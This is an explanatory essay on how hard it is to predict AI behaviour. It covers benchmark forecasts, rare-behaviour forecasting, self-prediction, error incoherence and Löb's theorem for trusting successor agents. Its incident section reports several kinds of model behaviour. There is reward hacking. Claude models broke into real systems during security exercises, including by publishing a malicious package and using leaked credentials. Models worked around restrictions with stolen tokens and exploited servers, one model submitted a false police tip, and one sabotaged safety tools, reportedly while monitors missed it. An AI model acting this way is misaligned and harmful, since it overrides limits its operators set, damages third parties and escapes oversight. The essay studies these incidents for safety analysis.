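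Success on checkable tasks is also a poor predictor of success on other work. METR's update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had warned of such gaps. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or more, and describes its own tasks as cleaner than real jobs.

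A high score on a general index doesn't guarantee good work on a particular employer's tasks either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of general ability.

### Predicting what a trained model will answer

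Anyone with access to a model can learn how often it gives each answer to a question by asking it repeatedly. Prediction is useful when there are too many questions to ask, or when it would be dangerous to test the model in the situation itself.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They generated many related questions and checked whether the model's answers matched what a person would infer from its explanation. The answers matched poorly, even for GPT-4, and explanations that sounded more plausible did not predict the answers any better.

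One reason is that an explanation can omit what caused the answer. The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right choice was always option A. On new questions the models chose A more often, and justified it with arguments that left out the pattern. A reader who believed those arguments would not have expected the answers to change when the examples did.

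Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They asked each model questions such as "If you were asked to continue this sentence, what would be the second character of your answer?" and then had it continue the sentence in a separate session. The models were not allowed to reason in writing first. Without training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of material from 32.6% to 49.4%.

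Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples to predict Llama's. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. They suggest that Llama may internally work out the answer it would give and then report a fact about it, which GPT-4o can't do because it is a different network. When they trained a model further to change its behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, although the training contained no statements about its behaviour.

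Here too, more ability doesn't produce better predictions, as with Stockfish's difficulty in predicting amateurs. But the method worked only for simple facts about short answers. It failed when the model had to anticipate something long, such as a story, which is still much shorter than an agent's week of work. It also didn't carry over to related tasks, such as the model coordinating with a copy of itself.

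Later evidence is mixed even for short answers. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's statements about its own judgements predicted those judgements no better than they predicted the judgements of a nearly identical model. Neither experiment tested a model with a reason to mislead the person asking.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

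A developer may need to know whether a model will ever do something, such as explain how to make a chemical weapon. Tests before release use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions. If one query in a million leads to the forbidden answer, a test of a thousand queries has about a one in a thousand chance of including such a query.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn something from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model usually draws its answers at random from a range of possibilities, so a query that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. The chance of a harmful answer is the query's *elicitation probability*. For a particular harmful sentence, a developer can compute this directly from the model's probabilities for each successive word, without waiting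 for the model to write it. The forecast then goes as follows:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n future queries, extend the line to the point where S = 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

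The line is straight because of how the highest values in a large sample are distributed. For a wide range of underlying distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line here.

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same fraction. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. For 10,000 queries, the forecast is then an exponent of about 2.7, or one in 460, and for 100,000 it is about 1.8, or one in 60.

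Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be.

| Test of the method | Gumbel line | Simpler method (log-normal curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst query's probability | factor of about 50 | factor of about 250 |
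| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | factor of about 20 | factor of about 300 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, though the probabilities vary across many powers of ten. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict behavior over 90,000. Underestimates matter most, because they make a model look safer than it is.

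The last row is about how small risks add up over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company writes for its own chatbot, and asked it two-option questions in which one option would give it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability the model would give that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do if it could act.

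The method forecasts whether a model will violate a property, such as never giving a certain kind of answer, without explaining why. It works only if there are signs of a failure before it happens. Wolfram's machine that adds one correctly up to 14 and fails at 15 shows no such signs. It has no chance of failing on the earlier numbers, so extrapolating from them would not reveal the error.

The forecast also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. People who want forbidden answers try another approach when one fails, and a model that could tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. The forecast applies only to the model tested. A developer can repeat the procedure on a more capable successor, but can't use the first model's line to predict where the successor's will lie.

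### Steady pursuit or scatter

Arguments that outcomes are predictable assume that the agent pursues something consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models' mistakes show this consistency. A model that keeps making the same mistake may be pursuing a wrong goal, whereas one that makes a different mistake each time looks more incoherent.

They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

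error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance as a share of the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. They answered four-option multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety.

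The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held for every task and every model. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Runs in which a model reasoned for longer than its median were much more incoherent than shorter runs, but about as accurate.

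As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer mistakes on both. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

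Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI on hard tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, knowing a model's goal would tell an observer less about what happens when it fails. If a friend gets you to the airport 95 times in 100 and ends up somewhere different each of the other five times, you can predict that a trip will probably succeed, but not where you will end up if it fails. Forecasts that rest on instrumental convergence would also be less reliable, because an agent that strays from its plan may not pursue the subgoals the plan requires.

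However, the measure can count a consistent aim as scatter. One example is a question with four options under the squared-error version of the split, which they also ran.

| How the model answers | Share of error that counts as scatter |
|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise any of the three wrong answers equally | 80% |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 70% |
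| Right 95% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 95% |

A model that sabotaged its work in the same way on one run in twenty would score 95%, higher than the model whose mistakes are spread at random. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a steady goal behind the failures. For the open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the wording of the answers varied, so answers that pursued the same bad end in different ways would also have counted as scatter.

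The tasks also had clear right answers that the models' training had aimed at. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, the consistent part of the error could dominate as models improve, and they call for more research on this.

Averaging can remove some scatter. In the *Hot Mess* experiments, the variance of o4-mini's averaged answers was inversely proportional to the number of attempts. An agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, but it can notice a mistake and repair it, as your friend does after a wrong turn. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Models from late 2026 finish tasks many times longer than the 2025 models in those experiments did, which they could hardly do if errors simply piled up.

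### Asking the same question twice

If a model's errors vary from run to run, a single test can make it look more reliable than it is. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed five times in a row only 86% of the time. In METR's tests, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others at some of the same tasks, and a single run would have shown only one of those outcomes.

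A model that is strong in general can also be weak at a particular kind of task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 visual problems that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models that summer, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The models mostly solved different problems, so one model's success on a problem did little to predict another's.

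Rewording test questions can also lower a model's accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rephrased questions from a widely used general-knowledge test without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of the original questions had probably appeared in the models' training text. A forecast based on a public test can therefore overestimate a model's accuracy even on reworded versions of the same questions.

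Most of these experiments need an examiner who knows the right answer, which becomes harder to arrange as models become more capable than their examiners, but consistency checks can find errors without one. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, anyone can see that at least one figure is wrong without knowing the outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied such checks to GPT-4's forecasts, and also rephrased questions to see whether the probabilities changed. It found many failures that people could verify, including in systems that outperform people. A superhuman system's consistency did not necessarily match its performance, and finding the worst failures could require a deliberate search, as it did with KataGo.

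Experiments on today's models can show whether a check works, but a more capable model has to be checked itself. Even if it passes, its answers could be wrong, because a model that always makes the same mistake, or always pursues the same wrong goal, can give perfectly consistent answers.

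## Unforeseen actions by AI systems in use

Researchers choose what to measure in an experiment, but developers also come across behaviour that nobody was looking for, during ordinary work or while testing something else. In each case, people failed to foresee the means the AI system used, the outcome it reached or the goal it was pursuing.

### High scores by the wrong route

Some of the oldest examples are of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the literal wording of its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims described virtual creatures he had evolved in a simulated world, some of them for speed over land. He had to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed, because a tall one could otherwise score well by falling over.

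In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there. The boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

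The researchers knew what the program was trained to maximise because they had chosen the score. Anyone who expected the boat to get a high score and finish the race would have been right only about the score. People had assumed that the two went together, and nobody foresaw how the program would get a high score without finishing.

Developers now expect such behaviour, which they often call *reward hacking*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists it among the risks tested, and the company also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for it. Developers can expect a model to exploit loopholes without knowing which one it will use. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in METR's tests, it was a new example of this known behaviour.

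A model's statements can also mislead a forecaster. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business evaluation after describing the practice as unethical. A forecaster who relied on that description would have expected the model to refuse.

In these cases the AI systems pursued goals that people had set. A possible exception is an experiment reported in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, in which an Anthropic model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

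### Security exercises that reached real companies

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a model must break into a simulated computer network and retrieve secret data, the "flag". In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attempting such exercises broke into real systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

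The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models. The model was trying to publish a package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to register. It first tried to use credentials for payment companies and to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number and open an email account. When that failed, it found a free disposable address that PyPI accepted. It published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security company's database.

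No tester could have listed those steps in advance. The goal was less surprising, since Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task. A forecaster who knew the goal and the model's skill would still have mispredicted the outcome, expecting the model to capture the flag in an exercise that had no solution within its intended scope. The incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work per run. When a goal is out of reach, a capable and persistent agent may do more damage than one that gives up, and we can't tell from the goal where that damage will occur.

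Explaining why the models acted as they did also proved harder than it first appeared. In July Anthropic reported that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after restarting the models from points within the original runs and changing the evidence they were given. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

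The other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had broken off its attack on realising that its target was real, yet it continued in most of the reruns, so its original run would have been a poor basis for predicting them.

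Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company then built, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

The search for further incidents found less serious ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions on real websites and servers, some of them run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged that the cases had had "minimal real-world impact".

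In most of these incidents, a model got around an obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) give details.

| Model | Obstacle | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | It could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis | Found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there |
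| Claude Mythos 5 | A state agency charged a fee for data that a researcher's statistics project needed | Took an access token (a digital key) from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Their tool for fetching web pages had limits meant to prevent attacks on websites | Disguised the addresses with a link-shortening service |

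Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". When we predict that a friend will get us to the airport, we rely on the same quality in the friend. If a road is closed because it is unsafe and the friend drives around the barrier to avoid a delay, we will still reach the airport, but we will have used the unsafe road. Persistence therefore makes it easier to predict the outcome but harder to predict that an agent will respect a restriction, unless respecting it is part of the agent's goal.

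In the university case, an observer could have guessed that Mythos Preview would try hard to finish the analysis. The method was unforeseen, and so was the side effect that a model ran commands on a server whose owners hadn't agreed to it.

### The false tip

The best-known case in the report involved no obstacle. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July the model filled in the form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the tip.

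The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny, citing the report, notes that they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but said this view might change.

Anyone who had read the instructions carefully could have foreseen that Haiku 4.5 would submit forms and that, over enough random pages, it would reach a form whose submissions go to people who act on them. Nobody could have predicted which page that would be, but this was because the pages were random, not because the model outsmarted anyone.

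Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the police website's records and never went to the police. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model made it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the company told the police on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

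The Hacker News, citing *The New York Times*, reports a similar failure in which Anthropic's agents filled out 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every case in the report. This is somewhat reassuring, but new versions of the attack on KataGo still worked after its developers had trained it against the version they knew.

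### Unforeseen proofs

AI systems can also surprise people by succeeding. On 6 October 2026, three days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of those problems.

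Here people knew the goal exactly, because a mathematical problem states what would count as solving it. They did not know which problems the model would make progress on, or how. It made progress on about 9% of them, so a prediction of success on a problem picked at random would usually have been wrong. METR's method, which forecasts from the time a task takes a skilled person, would not have helped much, because nobody knows how long an open problem takes to solve.

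Sometimes the answer itself was unexpected, as with OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month.

Checking a proof is much easier than predicting it. According to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that a proof checker can verify. The checker examines every step in the same way whether the idea is familiar or new, so a reader only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. People have to check the other papers themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

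A correct proof is correct no matter how it was found, so checking results is a possible safety strategy. But a proof checker examines only the proof, not what else the model did while finding it. Similarly, Mythos Preview's analysis might have been correct, but checking it would not have revealed the commands the model ran on the university's server.

### Surprises without a denominator

These cases are not a fair sample of what AI systems do. News outlets don't report on a model that stops at a login page and asks for help, and the October report covers only unintended actions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs with such behaviour.

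Companies also differ in what they disclose. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May, and according to Bot Mutiny, Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. A company that publishes more incidents than another may have worse-behaved models, or it may have searched harder.

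The count also depends on the search method. Anthropic used Claude to review many of its transcripts. In the company's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Incidents with innocent-sounding explanations may therefore be undercounted.

Where sources give a denominator, the rate depends heavily on which one we use. Anthropic's September assessment reports seven runs across four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives figures from separate tests of Mythos 5, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access.

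| Runs counted | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest scan | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts from that scan with signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Security tests in the first scan, where access seemed possible | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
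| Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident | not given | about 80% |

The rows cover different models and actions of differing severity, so they don't measure one underlying rate. But they show why "very rare" and "usual" can both be true of the same model. Most of the 481 million transcripts offered no opportunity to attack anyone, whereas the simulated copy was built to offer one. A forecaster needs the rate for situations like the one being forecast, and there may be too few similar runs to estimate it precisely. If AISI's runs were independent, nine in 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

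*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found through monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. If a model produced ten million completions a day, that could still mean several hundred cases.

It is also hard to say how surprising any of these events was, because few people had written down a prediction. Calculating Shannon surprise requires a probability stated before the event. Without one, people can easily decide afterwards that the event was obvious or unimaginable. Anthropic's pre-release tests come closest to a recorded forecast, and the company concedes that they gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its earlier system cards had described milder recklessness in these models' predecessors, so a careful reader might have predicted the kind of failure but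 not its scale.

AISI's result would support a forecast of about one run in five for Mythos 5 in the same test. Nobody is likely to find out whether that forecast is right, because AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its security tests.

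## Trusting an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5 in a security exercise without knowing which commands it would type, just as IBM's programmers set Deep Blue to play Kasparov without knowing its moves. But the programmers knew how Deep Blue searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so competently. Arbital uses the term *Vingean reflection* for this kind of reasoning, in which you judge what a thinking system will bring about although you can't predict exactly what it will do.

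The problem is harder when the builder is an AI. People may build a system that then builds a smarter one or rewrites its own code, and the safety of the final system then depends on how well the earlier one judged the change. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an artificial general who has to run an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to check that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom to make plans that nobody has listed. By Vinge's Principle, an AI can't check a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation.

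The parent therefore has to reason about the successor's actions in general terms. It can conclude that the successor will prove any action safe before taking it, but not that the successor will open gate 3. It can establish the general conclusion by reading the part of the successor's code that releases actions, however clever the rest of the code is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff developed this approach in a 2013 draft on *tiling agents*. A tiling agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Their work and its sequels came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, argues that the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the best expected result, is no help here because it doesn't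 reflect Vinge's Principle. The paper reviews work on agents that use formal proofs instead.

### The parent's argument

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a clever but not fully trusted part called the *suggester*. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default action. A simple part of the agent checks the proof. If the proof is faulty or missing, the agent takes the default action.

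Imagine that such an agent controls the gates of a dam above a town. Its default is to leave the gates as they are, and it moves one only with a proof that the town will stay dry. The agent is now considering whether to replace itself with a child that has a better suggester but uses the same proof system. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The child moves a gate only if it has a proof that the move is safe. Otherwise it leaves the gates alone.
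2. Leaving the gates alone is safe.
3. So whatever the child does, either it is safe or the child has a proof that it is safe.
4. If the child has a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
5. So whatever the child does is safe.

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the child's code, and it already relies on line 2. Because the parent acts only on what it can prove, it must also prove line 4, and it must do so within the proof system that line 4 is about. It cannot simply assume line 4, even though line 4 looks harmless because the child uses the same axioms and rules as the parent. We accept line 4 ourselves, or we would not have built the parent this way.

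### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is almost never possible. Let T be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let S be any statement. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theorem as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's work.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it L:

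L: "If T proves L, then S is true."

Kurt Gödel had shown how to write such sentences as statements about numbers. Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". The rest takes five steps:

1. Suppose that T proves L. T can also confirm that this proof exists, so it proves "T proves L". According to L, S follows from that, so T proves S.
2. Step 1 is an ordinary argument that T can carry out itself. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
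3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then S is true".
4. But that sentence is L, so T has proved L.
5. By step 1, T proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

In the dam example, S could be "opening every gate at the height of a flood is safe". If the parent could prove line 4 for every action, it could prove this statement too and would be willing to open the gates. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the parent would prove that no possible action is worse than the default.

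The parent can still accept any proof in front of it, but it can't promise in advance to accept proofs it hasn't seen. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver makes a similar distinction between approving one judgement by another agent and approving every judgement it might make. Delegating requires the second. The child could send each proof to the parent before acting, but then it would only be advising the parent.

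The obstacle also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that shares its proof system. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If it were, the current version might approve any plan, including, by luck, the best one.

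The problem also affects agents that do not prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### An agent that trusts itself too much

Simply adding line 4 to the agent's axioms could go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an informal example they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when or by whom. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing. It reasons that if it does nothing, its next self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no harm in waiting.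 Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that its next self's arguments are sound, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Here the obstacle keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument, so anyone who removes the obstacle has to make sure that the paradox doesn't come back.

### Successors that use weaker systems

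By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, but it can prove this about a weaker system. Starting from a system T₀, we can define T₁ as T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ as T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can then prove line 4 for a child that uses T₆, which completes the argument about the dam.

The child can do the same for a grandchild that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the newest agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites. Even an agent using a system stronger than all the numbered ones would have to give its first child some numbered system, so only finitely many rewrites could follow.

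The countdown also means that each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ can't. A later controller might search faster than its ancestors and still leave a gate shut when opening it would be safe, because it couldn't prove that it was safe, even though the rewrites were meant to make the agent more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify building the next and no agent's proof system falls below a fixed strength. Both methods have drawbacks. In one, each agent trusts the next on a condition that it can verify for any given number but can't prove for all numbers. As a side effect, the agents can prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, a claim that almost no mathematician believes.

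Fallenstein found a better result the same year, an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next one's proofs can be trusted, but only for statements that something holds at every future time, where a computer can check any particular time. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a statement if the AI's surroundings are computable, because a computer can then check whether the AI has destroyed the world by time t. The result doesn't cover "the button will eventually get pressed", which is the type of statement behind the procrastination paradox.

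Many safety properties have the right form, since they require that something never happens. But the result assumes that somebody has defined "destroyed the world" precisely enough for a computer to check.

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose that two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" would be true. The programs' proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. A version with limited time to search for proofs also cooperates with its copy if the limit is large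 enough. Neither copy has to simulate the other, but the method works only because each can read the other's code.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent may not need certainty about its successor, but giving up certainty is not enough to solve the problem of trusting it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein then showed that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form.

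Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues made more progress in 2016 with *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The probabilities work like prices. If the system gives a 30% probability to the statement that Rule 30's trillionth centre cell is black, a trader can pay 30 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The system must set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. It therefore can't keep making a mistake that a fast program could detect and exploit.

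A system that meets this condition learns to trust its own future opinions. If you ask it how probable a statement is, assuming that it will later give that statement a probability above 90%, then in the long run it will answer about 90% or more. This is a weaker form of line 4, and it avoids Löb's theorem because it guarantees only approximate confidence. But the guarantee applies in the long run, and nobody can say how long that is. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that the system's early beliefs can be almost anything.

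Their paper looks for conditions under which an agent that reasons with probabilities will leave itself unchanged. They define one agent as *trusting* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents in the paper choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation they would face.

One version of this agent chooses a response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If the world rewards agents only for what they do, not for how they think, it's easy to prove that this agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because its original plan could already include anything it could force its later self to do. But this doesn't solve the problem of trusting an unpredictable successor, because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do.

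The other version decides what to do as each situation arises. It knows that it will later choose whichever action its decision rule rates best, but not which action that will be. Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it trusts choices that it can't predict.

Two of the assumptions are very strong. First, each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications, whereas a real AI that retrained itself would change its responses to almost everything. Second, the agent must estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation" of Vinge's Principle. They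 describe the theorems as sketches.

A second paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski calls this an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Demski now wants to model two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, to study when one should trust the other. Human trust in AI differs from self-trust because people and AI systems reason differently, so people can't argue that an AI must be sound because it thinks as they do.

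### A checker outside the agent

Line 4 is a problem because the parent must approve all of the child's future proofs at once. Nobody has to do that if a separate program checks each proof when the child produces it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) built a programming language that works this way. Its programs can change how the language itself runs, but each change must come with a proof that existing programs will keep giving the same results. The proof checker Lean checks that proof before the change takes effect.

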